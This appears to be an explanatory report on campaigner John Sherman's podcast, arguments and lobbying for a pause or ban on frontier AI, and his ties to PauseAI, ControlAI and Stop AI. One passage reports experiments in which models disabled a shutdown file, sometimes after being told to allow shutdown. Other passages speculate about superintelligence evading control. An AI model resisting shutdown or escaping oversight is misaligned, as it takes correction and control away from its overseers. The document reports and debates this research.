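# John Sherman's calls for a pause or ban on frontier AI development

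## Who John Sherman is and why he wants frontier AI stopped

John Sherman is an American podcast host and former television journalist who campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time and the work of building stronger ones. He thinks this work is likely to cause human extinction within a few years. Since October 2023 he has made that case on *For Humanity*, a podcast for people who do not work in technology. He has also worked with the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI. By 2026 he had come to doubt that laws and treaties alone would be enough.

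### From local television to *For Humanity*

Sherman was a writer and reporter at WBAL-TV in Baltimore, where one of his investigations won a 2004 Peabody Award, a leading American prize for broadcasting. According to the prize citation, *Chesapeake Bay Pollution Investigation*, a resident's tip led his team to a sewage plant in Centreville, Maryland, that was spilling raw sewage into the bay, at worst hundreds of thousands of gallons of it. Falsified plant documents hid the leak. The team found that the motive was planned new housing, which would have strained the plant further while enriching people in city politics. The reports helped get the construction put on hold and officials removed. Sherman's later case about AI is similar in that it involves insiders who profit from a danger and a public that would object if it knew.

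His other honours include a duPont-Columbia Award, a national Emmy and sixteen regional ones, according to a friend's late 2023 profile of him on Brockel Press. By then Sherman had left the news business and was running Storyfarm, the production company he founded. In the profile, he said his alarm about AI began in March 2023, when he came across a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has researched AI safety for more than twenty years. Sherman described himself as "an optimist to my core and a lover of technology" and said that one article overturned his view of the future. The article, whose headline called for AI developers to "shut it all down", introduced him to both the argument about extinction and the demand for a halt seven months before his first episode.

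That episode, "Please Look Up", came out on 30 October 2023. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity* reproduces its notes, which open with "How bout we choose not to just all die?" The second episode was billed as "no tech background required", and in the seventh, in December, mothers gave their views instead of experts. Most of these notes are unsigned, so they are good evidence of how the show presents its case but weaker evidence of Sherman's own wording.

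In May 2025, the Center for AI Safety appointed Sherman to a post he has since left. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, credited the show with over 150,000 YouTube subscribers. It is harder to tell how many of them watch. Sherman now directs The AI Risk Network, a group of podcasts. A commenter on its funding appeal, *Amplifying AI extinction risk awareness before it's too late*, said the videos had a great many views and very few likes, and asked whether the project had bought the views. Lindsay Langenhoven, who works on the shows, did not say whether it had, but replied that viewers are free not to press "like" and that the team had lately "prioritized reach".

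### What the developers admit

In May 2026 Sherman explained his argument to Elena Schlossberg, a campaigner against data centers in Virginia who had not heard it before and was a guest on The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. According to the show's page, he told her that the companies building AI models say the models could cause human extinction, and that leading scientists agree. He said the developers admit they do not fully understand or control what they are building, and that a system designed to learn and explore will not stay inside the guardrails once it is vastly more intelligent than its overseers. The first episodes of 2023 already contain most of this argument, along with the claim that the public never agreed to the risk.

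Sherman has cited AI developers' own warnings from the start. The notes to his show's first episode say that developers "openly admit" their work could wipe out humanity, perhaps in as little as two to ten years. Within three weeks the notes gave the figure as two years, though the show's page still gave the longer range in 2026. There is public evidence for the admission itself. Later episodes link to a one-sentence 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", which some 300 AI experts signed, according to Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects individual estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic,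 gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

These people do concede that AI could kill everyone, so Sherman has good support on that point. Their estimates do not support his two-year timeline or his view that catastrophe is more likely than survival, and Amodei's figure includes bad outcomes short of extinction.

Some critics distrust the admissions altogether. In Iowa PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe are misleading and that the industry should stop issuing them. Suspicion grew in September 2026, when many observers took a post on the subject by Hubinger, of Anthropic, for either a blunder or fear marketing. The post came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. A commercial motive is a fair reason to discount what a company says about its own product, but a poor reason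 to discount Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has said much the same for years.

A chief executive who sincerely sees a one-in-four chance of disaster and keeps building has evidently concluded that building is still the better course. Sherman accepts what such people say about the danger but rejects their judgement about what to do. He may be right to reject it, but he needs other premises, because their admissions alone justify care and outside scrutiny rather than a stop.

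### Systems that nobody can align or read

The trailer for the first episode called alignment and interpretability "the two biggest unsolved problems in AI safety". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Interpretability means working out, from a model's internal activity, why it does what it does. The second and third episodes took one problem each. According to their notes, the makers have "no idea how to control their technology", and no one has any clue how the systems work inside. Sherman used milder words under his own name in 2025, when he spoke of "machines we cannot control, and don't even understand" and said "This needs to stop". Idealist's *The AI Risk Network*, his network's entry in a directory of nonprofits, connects those two statements by saying that the companies spend their time and money making the systems "stronger, not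 safer".

By 2026 there was experimental evidence on both sides of this. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee who runs Palisade Research, described some of it to Sherman in June, in an episode that The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* summarises. His team gave models math problems to solve on a virtual computer and, partway through, sent a notice that the machine was about to shut down. The models found the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it so that they could finish. The researchers then told the models plainly to allow the shutdown even if work remained, but the models still rewrote the file a meaningful share of the time.

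That is close, on a small scale, to what Sherman had been warning about since 2023. But Ladish presented it more as a measurement than a horror story, and he also reported progress. Researchers can now detect when a model is considering whether it is being tested, even if it doesn't mention this, and current models do not yet appear to have strong long-term goals. By then it was an exaggeration to say "no one has any clue", but it was still fair to say, roughly as Ladish does, that researchers don't know nearly enough.

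This step in the argument comes closest to supporting a halt, because it is hard to defend building a stronger version of a system that already overrides a plain instruction to stop. But if the problem is that nobody can align these systems yet, the reason to stop ends once somebody can. Until then, it applies to more powerful models and hardly at all to those already in use. A halt may also be unnecessary even before alignment is solved. In September 2024, Sherman interviewed Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on technical AI risk, about whether developers could control a model without having solved it. If they could, unsolved alignment would call for strict supervision, and a halt would need a separate argument that supervision fails as models get smarter.

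### Why a smarter system would not obey

Sherman's argument that it would fail has changed over the years. He gave one version in March 2024 to programmers at a Microsoft office near Philadelphia. He spoke about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system at least as good as people at most mental work, and about the superintelligence that might follow, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. According to *An A.I. Expert Came to Town* in Philadelphia Magazine, he asked the programmers to imagine themselves as ants, because people would one day see AI as an ant sees a human, with little understanding of it and no power over it. He told them such a system need not be evil or sentient, only smart enough to use its powers to reach its goals. He described, as an example, an AI that decides people are a problem and hires strangers over the internet to mix a poison gas.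 The reporter found the talk "compelling and alarming" but was not fully convinced, because the subject demands so much speculation.

Two years later, in the April 2026 episode with Daniel Roher, a documentary filmmaker, Sherman based his argument on curiosity instead of goals. As a thought experiment, he asked why a system "a million times smarter than us" would put up with human control if intelligence is curious by nature. This argument is easier to grasp than the one in his Philadelphia talk, but weaker. The earlier argument assumed only that a capable system pursues some goal and that people can get in the way. The newer one assumes that intelligence makes a system restless and impatient with supervision, and nothing in the notes to either 2026 episode supports that assumption.

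Roher asked Sherman whether a system that smart couldn't equally become a benevolent guide. Roher had just made a film about AI and calls himself an "apocaloptimist". He told Toronto Life, in *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, that the word means someone who refuses to choose between a technology that ends the world and one that saves it. He also told Sherman that he would rather work on what people can do now than speculate about superintelligence. The network's notes contain no reply from Sherman on benevolence.

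Others have answered the point. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that powerful AIs could kill people without malice. If they do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect". On that view, benevolence is only one of many possible outcomes. In another episode, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked the host to imagine a version of Aguirre who thinks and acts a thousand times faster than everyone else. He argued that nobody could restrain such a person against his will, and that he would be very hard to manage even if he wanted to be a good employee. So a benevolent superintelligence might spare humanity, but people would still not control it.

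Still, Roher's objection seriously weakens the curiosity argument, which gives no reason to expect hostility rather than kindness. It weakens the case for stopping much less. To proceed safely, a developer would need reason to think the system will be benevolent, and the mere possibility that it will be is not enough. The objection does undercut Sherman's considerable confidence in doom.

Schlossberg also doubted Sherman's case because she thought it depended on current models being self-aware, which she did not believe they were. The Philadelphia version of his case did not depend on this. She could still imagine an AI making mistakes so quickly, and on such a scale, that they set off something irreversible. She therefore concluded, without assuming superintelligence, that AI development should slow down.

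### What a p(doom) of 75% can show

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, usually extinction. In September 2024 Sherman hosted a debate between the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose P(doom) was 99.999%, and the podcaster Liron Shapira, whose was 50%. Sherman put his own at 75%. In the Roher episode of April 2026 he put it at 75–80%, with the catastrophe expected in two to five years (2028–2031).

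The show's notes give no calculation behind either number. Events could not settle whether 75% was right, because that figure also allows a one-in-four chance that humanity survives. The dates are easier to test, and an uneventful 2031 would count against them. Other people's estimates show little agreement. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* appeared only a year or so after its writer had published a figure of 3.38%. *AI Might Kill Everyone*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, gives the writer's own estimate as a few percent and reports that a philosopher he knows says about 30%. A commenter on the post, reasoning from the typical lifespan of mammal species, arrives at one in ten million for the next decade. Sherman's number is several million times that last one. People who disagree by that much are using different methods, and comparing their results will not show which method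 is sound.

Sherman's demands are consistent with the odds he gives for a catastrophe. Anyone who sincerely believed those odds would think better safety testing was far too little to demand.

Sherman's 75% is not enough to show that other people should want a halt, because it estimates only the chance of catastrophe if development continues (*p*), not the chance if it stops (*q*). A halt is worth having when (*p* − *q*) multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe is greater than what people would lose from the halt, including the benefits of AI. If some developers evaded a halt, or if it only passed the lead to someone less careful, *q* could be nearly as high as *p*, and a high *p* would be little reason to halt. But with eight billion lives at stake, a halt that lowered the risk by a single percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, so people with a far lower p(doom)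 than Sherman's could still back one if they thought it would work. They could also favour other responses, such as the donations and career changes that *AI Might Kill Everyone* calls for at its end.

### Nobody asked the public

The argument from consent does not depend on such arithmetic. According to the notes for the show's seventh episode, from December 2023, "30-something tech dudes" believe that they have "our authorization" to gamble with the lives of our children and of "our children's yet unborn children". The notes continue, "They do not have this authorization." In 2026, Ladish similarly complained that a handful of companies are taking on enormous risk for everyone else and that "almost no one signed up for it".

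This argument hardly depends on the odds, so Sherman can make it to people who think his p(doom) is far too high. If a company may not expose strangers to a serious chance of death without asking them, then a 5% chance is as wrong as a 75% chance, and the developers' own estimates are high enough to make the case. He can also point to opinion polls as evidence that the public actively objects. According to the notes for an autumn 2024 episode, 60–80% of the public oppose building artificial superintelligence, though the notes do not name the pollsters.

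It is less clear that the remedy is a halt. In *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, an appeal for $300,000, Sherman complained that the public "is being left out of the conversation" and asked only for a voice for ordinary people and "common-sense AI safety measures". On that reading, companies would have to stop only until the public had heard the case and decided, and a vote to go ahead would count as consent. The seventh episode's mention of unborn children suggests a much stricter rule. They cannot vote, so no ballot could authorize the risk to them, and a halt on those grounds would last as long as the risk did. The same rule would forbid many other things governments do, from keeping nuclear weapons to burning coal.

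## What he asks governments to do: pause, ban, treaty and regulation

Sherman has campaigned for a halt to frontier AI development since 2023 but has not set out a detailed policy of his own. Most of the detail comes from campaigns he has promoted and guests he has interviewed. His demand became more definite over time. In 2023 he wanted the companies slowed down somehow, in 2024 he backed a pause, and in late 2025 his shows took up a ban on superintelligence. Throughout, he also asked for ordinary regulation, which would let the companies keep building.

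### From "look up" to a pause

In November 2023 Sherman told Brockel Press that his show would "look at what you might do to help save humanity", but he did not mention a law. He came closest to a policy that year in an interview with Yampolskiy. According to the episode's notes on My Podcast Data, the two discussed a "drastic step" the federal government could take to slow the big AI companies. The notes do not name the step, but they link to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023 its signatories had asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

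Sherman gave his listeners links to the letter, which asked for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky, whose *Time* article had first alarmed Sherman and won him over, thought that was too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide shutdown.

By August 2024 the notes included the appeal "JOIN THE FIGHT, help Pause AI". PauseAI US, the group's American branch, wants frontier development to stop until it is safe to proceed. From October the notes also promoted Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban, without stating a preference between the two positions. When Sherman went to Washington that December to lobby congressional staff, the notes described his request only as "AI regulation", which could mean a pause, a ban or something much weaker.

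His best-known demand, "This needs to stop", dates from May 2025, when the Center for AI Safety announced his appointment. In the same sentence, he said that stopping "starts with the general public understanding the dire moment we are in", but he did not specify which work should stop, who should stop it or when it could resume. His network's entry on Idealist similarly reads "This has to stop before it's too late", then calls for public awareness. In a funding appeal, his nonprofit GuardRailNow, which runs the network, asks only for "responsible AI governance".

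A campaigner addressing the general public does not need to draft statutes, and a vague demand can unite people who would argue over a precise one. But a legislator persuaded by Sherman would still not know which bill to vote for.

Sherman described a pause most clearly in a mid-2026 episode of *Warning Shots*, The AI Risk Network's weekly news show, which he hosts with Shapira and Michael Zafiris. According to the show's notes, he compared AI development to motor racing, where a caution flag makes every driver slow from two hundred miles an hour to about ten until the track is clear. The comparison explains why companies might accept a pause that none would begin alone, since nobody loses position when everyone slows down together. But his proposal lacks an equivalent of the race officials who throw the flag and can see when the track is clear, and nobody on the show could say who would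 do that for AI.

### A ban with two conditions

The demand for a ban had a more definite text behind it, the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The Marketing AI Institute quotes the two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

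Sherman and his co-hosts discussed the statement on 26 October. In its notes, The AI Risk Network calls the statement a far bolder demand than the one-sentence warning of 2023 and suggests that "ban superintelligence" could become the movement's new rallying cry. It does not mention whether Sherman signed the statement. It also describes the first condition as "scientific proof", which is much stricter than consensus. Scientists can broadly agree that a system is safe on strong but incomplete evidence, but proving that a superintelligence is safe may never be possible, so a ban that lasted until then could easily be permanent.

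Both conditions have to hold, so the public could keep the ban in place even if every expert thought superintelligence was safe. That fits Sherman's complaint that nobody asked ordinary people. Neither the statement nor the notes explain how to measure consensus or buy-in. A government could use polls, a referendum or a vote in the legislature, which might give different answers. The statement also doesn't specify who would enforce the ban.

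The harder problem is deciding when the ban applies. Developers do not usually know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a company could expect a modest improvement and end up with a model the law forbids. A pause on all frontier development avoids this by stopping much earlier, but it gives up whatever benefits the next few models would have brought. The pause is the more consistent demand for someone who expects catastrophe as soon as Sherman does. A ban on superintelligence alone suits people who think superintelligence is still some way off and that regulators will recognize when developers are getting close to it.

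The statement drew what the network called a "fierce backlash", particularly from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball later debated Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, on Shapira's show, and much of the debate was about national security and competition with China. A ban that only some countries obeyed could give the lead to countries that ignored it, and the statement's two conditions don't address this risk.

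### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He wanted the ban to be permanent and also renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI. This report compares the bill with demands Sherman made before it, and the comparison is not his own.

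Sanders asked for both halts that Sherman's shows had promoted, one on superintelligence and one on the most advanced models short of it. He went further than the Superintelligence Statement by asking for a permanent ban, with no conditions for lifting it. Sherman's argument that alignment is unsolved supports a temporary ban, while his argument about unborn children supports a lasting one.

Unlike most of Sherman's demands, the bill would also have a government to enforce it. But it would be only one government, and he worries about an AI system that could kill everyone no matter where it was built.

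One objection to the bill is that its definitions cover AI already in use. If so, a law presented as a ban on a future technology would also ban existing products, which goes further than the argument from unsolved alignment supports. It would also make the bill far harder to pass, since legislators would be voting against tools their constituents use.

Superintelligence is hard to define in law, because a drafter has to decide which mental tasks count towards it and how many are required. *Warning Shots* covered AI that had beaten emergency doctors at triage, and a model that found security flaws in code that experts had been checking for two decades. A law that defined superintelligence as beating experts in a few important fields could therefore cover current systems, while one that required superiority in every field might apply only after the dangerous model existed.

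The usual alternative is to regulate by the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. A fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. In March 2026 the show reported that Google had made AI six times more efficient. If the same gain applied to training, a developer could reach a given level of ability with a sixth of the computing power and stay well under a limit set the year before.

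In April, Sherman had supported a cruder measure, a moratorium on building new data centers, the sites where companies train and run AI. His reason was mainly political. According to the notes, he thought even an imperfect national moratorium would show that the companies did not have the public's unconditional consent. It would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because officials can see a building site. But companies could still train models in existing data centers.

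### Who would police a treaty

Sherman wants international agreement, although by March 2026 he no longer thought that laws and treaties alone would be enough. He has not said which countries would have to sign, what they would give up, or what would happen to one that cheated. In April, he and Roher touched on nuclear weapons as a precedent for international institutions. The AI Risk Network's notes on his interview with the AI researcher David Krueger earlier that year list "whether treaties can work" as a topic but do not include an answer.

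Politics is one obstacle. In September 2025, Sherman and his co-hosts discussed how American leaders were rejecting global oversight of AI and treating extinction as "fictional". The following spring, Sanders held an event in Washington at which Tegmark, Krueger and two Chinese scientists argued for international cooperation. Some critics on the right accused Sanders of giving away state secrets and being soft on China. Zafiris called politics "the fog machine obscuring the bigger fire". That is a fair complaint about the reaction, but anyone who wants a treaty with China has to persuade people who distrust China, and dismissing their objections will not persuade them.

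Verification is the other obstacle. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist who spoke with Sherman about it in December 2025, proposes checking who is using AI chips and for what. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. If treaty members counted these chips and tracked where they were and who was renting them, they could notice a forbidden training run without inspecting anyone's software.

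Foster also warned that anonymous, encrypted computing could let a rogue group or a rogue AI use the chips undetected. Smuggling is a more familiar problem. In March 2026, *Warning Shots* covered a report that smugglers had used a hairdryer to peel the stickers off racks of Nvidia hardware and get $2.5 billion worth past American export controls. Chip tracking would have to withstand smuggling of this kind, and a treaty would need inspectors inside the countries least willing to admit them. Controlling chips still looks more workable than policing ideas or code. The network's account of Sherman's For Humanity interview with Jon Billow, whose firm equips data centers, described controls on computing power as the most feasible near-term safeguard.

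### Rules for companies that keep building

Sherman's guests have also proposed rules that don't require a general halt. In March 2025 he interviewed Aguirre about *Keep the Future Human*, a campaign for four measures. Aguirre wants governments to track the computing power that goes into large AI systems and put a hard cap on it. He also wants much stricter legal liability for the makers of the most dangerous systems, and safety requirements that rise with a system's power. The cap would amount to a ban on the largest systems, while the other measures would make development slower and more expensive.

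These are Aguirre's proposals, and Sherman gave them a platform without adopting them as his own. Sherman's own priority in that interview was funding for media projects. According to the notes on My Podcast Data, he asked Aguirre why the Future of Life Institute was holding on to a donation worth more than $650 million, and then asked for $10 million of it. He was convinced that he could make extinction a dinner-table subject across America within six months. He evidently thought the movement needed public attention more than policy ideas, and the number of his guests who arrived with a plan supports that view.

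Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, talked to Sherman in October 2025 about the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored to make developers of frontier models write safety plans and disclose more about serious risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version that December, and its requirements are set to take effect in January 2027. New York can penalise companies that break these rules, but a company that follows them can keep building stronger models, even a superintelligence if it is able to. For someone as pessimistic as Sherman, the act can be at most a first step.

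Regulation could come closer to a halt if it placed the burden of proof on the companies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed this with Sherman later that October, in a conversation that covered liability and "provable safety". A government could require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, as regulators already do with medicines. If no developer could meet the standard, the rule would work as a ban until one could. It would also answer one of the questions Sherman leaves open, but only if it applied before training as well as before release, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released.

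### The limit on means

The Center for AI Safety appointed Sherman in May 2025 and dismissed him within weeks, after critics circulated his comment that people would attack AI labs if they understood the danger. He had made the comment on a podcast, during hours of talk about how people ought to react to the risk, and it spread in a compilation of clips.

His critics thought the remark came dangerously close to encouraging violence. They argued that a spokesman has to consider his least stable listeners, some of whom might take a prediction that people would burn down labs as permission to do it. Defenders replied that he had described a reaction without calling for one. Some also accused the Center of giving in to a pressure campaign, or asked why it had hired him without listening to his show. Others who shared his fears thought that an organisation that needs allies to pass legislation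 may not be able to keep a spokesman who talks this way, even if there is a place for him elsewhere in the movement.

Sherman's defenders are right that a prediction is not an instruction, but his prediction presented attacking a lab as the natural response of anyone who properly understood the facts. The Center shares some responsibility for the tone. Its announcement quoted Sherman describing extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", and the Center had made him its national spokesman because of such language. On 5 June 2025, Sherman said that violence is never acceptable.

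The argument resumed in April 2026, after attacks on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On Doom Debates, Shapira and Steven Balik, an activist investor, debated whether people who warn of extinction were to blame because they were "calling for violence". Shapira debated the question again that year with John Alioto, this time over the *Time* article that had converted Sherman. In it, Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In the transcript he published, Shapira says that he has never called for violence and that he supports a democratically adopted international treaty that its members would enforce against violators, with airstrikes as the last resort. Alioto objected that this misstated Yudkowsky's position.

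Shapira's distinction between a private attack and a state enforcing a treaty is sound, and most people accept it for other weapons. Even so, the strictest version of a worldwide halt relies on the threat of military force. Sherman states his own rule against violence without specifying whether it covers states, so it is unclear how far he would let a government go to stop a country that kept building.

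A high p(doom) does not justify private attacks either. Arson might delay one company for a few months while its competitors continued, which would barely change the odds of catastrophe. It would also help politicians dismiss everyone asking for a pause.

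## How he asks listeners to press legislators, and the link with PauseAI and ControlAI

### From the dinner table to Congress

Sherman wants voters to pressure legislators into acting. In his plan, a viewer who learns that AI could kill everyone brings it up at home, then joins a campaign group or contacts a legislator, until legislators have heard from enough people to pass a law. He described the first half of this plan on a funding page for Dads Against AGI, a nonprofit he founded with Louis Berman, a programmer and currency trader. He wrote that once people understand the risk, "They take action," but didn't say what action.

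To find these people, Sherman made short YouTube videos that opened with a life tip, a meme or a surprising fact and ended with a warning about AI. He said that 20–30% of viewers of some of these videos subscribed to the podcast, and he wanted a million subscribers within six to nine months. The method reaches people who would never search for the subject, but someone who subscribed after watching a life tip is probably less likely to phone a senator than someone who came looking for the show.

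Others in the field had also decided that the public needed more attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a Bay Area gathering where Ladish joined a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. Ladish thought there was now plenty of research on AI evading human control but too few people who could explain it. Sherman later discussed Ladish's shutdown experiments with him.

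### What the show notes asked for

The show's requests to listeners began in August 2024, when it invited them to PauseAI's weekly meeting on Discord, an online chat service, according to the notes on My Podcast Data. In September it added a link to PauseAI's page on local organizing, for people who wanted to raise awareness "in your community". By the end of that month Sherman had started his own weekly video meeting on Thursday evenings. In its notes for 14 October, the show told listeners to join Stop AI, and from December 2024 to 22 April 2025 it asked them to support both groups, alongside links for monthly donations of $1 to $100.

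Both links were gone from the notes of 12 May, when Sherman introduced himself as the Center for AI Safety's director of public engagement. Those notes included requests to subscribe and share the episode. In August 2025, after the Center had dismissed him, the show still sent listeners to the Center's *Take Action on AI*, a page that finds a visitor's federal and state representatives and sends them a message about AI regulation. This was the show's most direct route to a legislator. The notes from 2024 and 2025 contain no explicit request to call or write to one, though Sherman may have made such a request on air. The notes to his October interview with Bores came close with the line "the public must speak up now".

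By the end of 2025, Sherman usually asked listeners to subscribe. Subscriptions help a media company grow, but they leave listeners with nothing to do after the episode. His 2024 requests fitted his plan better, because a local group can give a worried person a task and a date.

### The trip to Washington

In December 2024 Sherman, who grew up in Washington as the son of a congressional staffer, went to lobby Congress himself. He, Berman and Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, spoke to House and Senate staff. Sherman described the visits in an episode called "AGI Goes To Washington". According to its notes, the episode covers what the three "saw and heard", but the notes do not name an office or bill, or give anyone's reply.

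His companions' work gives a better idea of what the staff probably heard. De Simone wrote that PauseAI US concentrated on persuading Congress that international coordination on AI is "both feasible and necessary", and on countering the argument that America must build AGI first to beat China. He had been lobbying in Washington since August and had spoken to 16 offices, from both parties. Many had never heard that people might lose control of AI. He found them more receptive than one might expect, and occasionally open even to a pause, which he presented as "pro-safe innovation". This is a lobbyist's account of his own meetings, and staffers can easily be receptive in a short meeting without committing to anything. Still, it suggests that many offices had not yet formed a view in 2024.

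The three men were already working together on a larger plan. PauseAI US's *Gov't Action Kit* (2024), dated September, lists Berman as project lead and Sherman as responsible for content. They meant to send a package to about 600 politicians, including every member of Congress and every governor. Each package would contain a signed letter from a volunteer in the politician's constituency, two books by Berman, a booklet of ideas for legislation, a T-shirt and a baseball cap. The budget was $50,000, of which Berman had pledged $10,000. The package would not include a draft bill, and the plan warned supporters not to expect the kits to lead directly to a law.

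The plan also acknowledged that PauseAI's volunteers had met dozens of politicians in America and abroad with "mixed" results, and that no government had passed a law or issued an order in line with its proposal. De Simone had more success earlier, as an environmental organizer, when he contributed to a clean-energy law in Massachusetts and restrictions on pesticides in California. So the methods can work, at least with state legislators and on familiar subjects. Nobody has publicly connected a bill, a hearing or a change of position to the December meetings.

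### PauseAI and the lawful route

PauseAI is the group closest to Sherman in aims and people. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and that it first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, heads the separate American organisation.

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wanted to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people knew how to build them safely and keep them "under democratic control". By the following February, PauseAI (2025) had replaced the GPT-4 threshold with "the most powerful general AI systems" and called the pause temporary. The new wording was easier to defend because companies were already selling models stronger than GPT-4, but it left unclear which systems the pause would cover. The two conditions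 for ending the pause match Sherman's arguments about alignment and consent.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a treaty because companies and countries gain so much from being first that the group expects none of them to stop alone. It cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can agree to give up a technology. Those precedents are encouraging, but countries had far less to lose by giving up either technology than they would by giving up frontier AI. In *Pause World*, Elmore would accept a treaty between only the United States and China as a start.

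PauseAI organizes protests, petitions and meetings with politicians, and it forbids breaking the law. Sherman had a formal tie to it through at least one project, the kits. Berman co-founded Dads Against AGI with Sherman and was a volunteer lobbyist for PauseAI US. He gave Dads Against AGI $20,000, according to his profile on Manifund, a funding platform. The rest of Sherman's relationship with PauseAI was promotion and interviews, including a 2024 film, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which he talked to Elmore.

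### Stop AI and civil disobedience

Stop AI grew out of a quarrel inside PauseAI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out". The two men started Stop AI in 2024. In its proposal, Stop AI asks governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, and in a July 2025 press release it also demands that they shut down OpenAI. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its tactics to those of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

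In his notes, Sherman told people to join Stop AI one week before the group planned to block the entrance to OpenAI's office with a sit-in. One of the organisers explained the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), insisting that the protest would be peaceful and conceding that a small group could only be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" unless many other communities joined in. For the next several months, the links in Sherman's notes could lead listeners to letter-writing evenings or to protests where they might be arrested.

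Sherman has no known formal tie to Stop AI, and the permanent ban it seeks goes further than the pause he was backing at the time. The notes to his autumn 2025 episodes no longer carried the link. That November, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute, in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence, and he then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to non-violence.

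Alarmed listeners may therefore do something other than contact a legislator. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence, and cited Sherman's film with Elmore as an example. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues instead that frightened people are more dangerous when they are alone and nobody offers them a peaceful way to act. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server but had no role in the group. Both arguments are plausible, and one attack is too little evidence to decide between them. But PauseAI's argument supports raising the alarm only when the person who does so also suggests something lawful to do, so it counts against notes that only ask people to subscribe.

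### ControlAI and the ready-made letter

ControlAI wants a global prohibition on superintelligence but would leave most other AI alone. It refuses to support measures that do not deal with extinction, including data center moratoriums. Sherman, by contrast, backed a moratorium for its political message. ControlAI judges a measure by whether it would stop everyone, including China, from building superintelligence, which an American moratorium would not do. Miotti (2026) made ControlAI's case in *Time* that September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

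ControlAI's *Write to your representative* supplies a complete email about the danger of extinction, with a blank for the official's name, and directs people in the United States and Britain to tools that make sending it easier. The group says people have used its tools to send American officials more than 195,000 messages in favour of a prohibition. It also says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, a figure that counts the two groups together. ControlAI (2025) announced in November that 90 politicians in Britain supported its campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. It also pays video creators to talk about the risk.

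Sherman's visible links with ControlAI are mostly through guests on his show, *For Humanity*. Connor Leahy, who now runs ControlAI's American work, appeared in November 2024 as head of the AI company Conjecture. The show's notes had recommended a speech by Max Winga since August 2024, and Winga was a guest in January 2025. In 2026, Winga debated Sherman as a member of ControlAI. These appearances show that Sherman and his guests agree on the danger, but don't make him part of ControlAI's campaign.

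### Many opponents, few campaigners

Sherman raised the plan's main difficulty himself in his autumn 2024 interview with Elmore. The notes include this question: if 60–80% of the public oppose building superintelligence, "why is the movement to stop it still so small?"

The range fits a September 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which Stop AI quotes in its press release. In it, 63% of Americans said regulators should "actively prevent AI superintelligence", which supports Sherman's claim. The survey also found that 76% agreed that preventing AI from "quickly reaching superhuman capabilities" should be an important policy goal. That question is partly about speed, so someone could agree and still accept superintelligence that arrived slowly.

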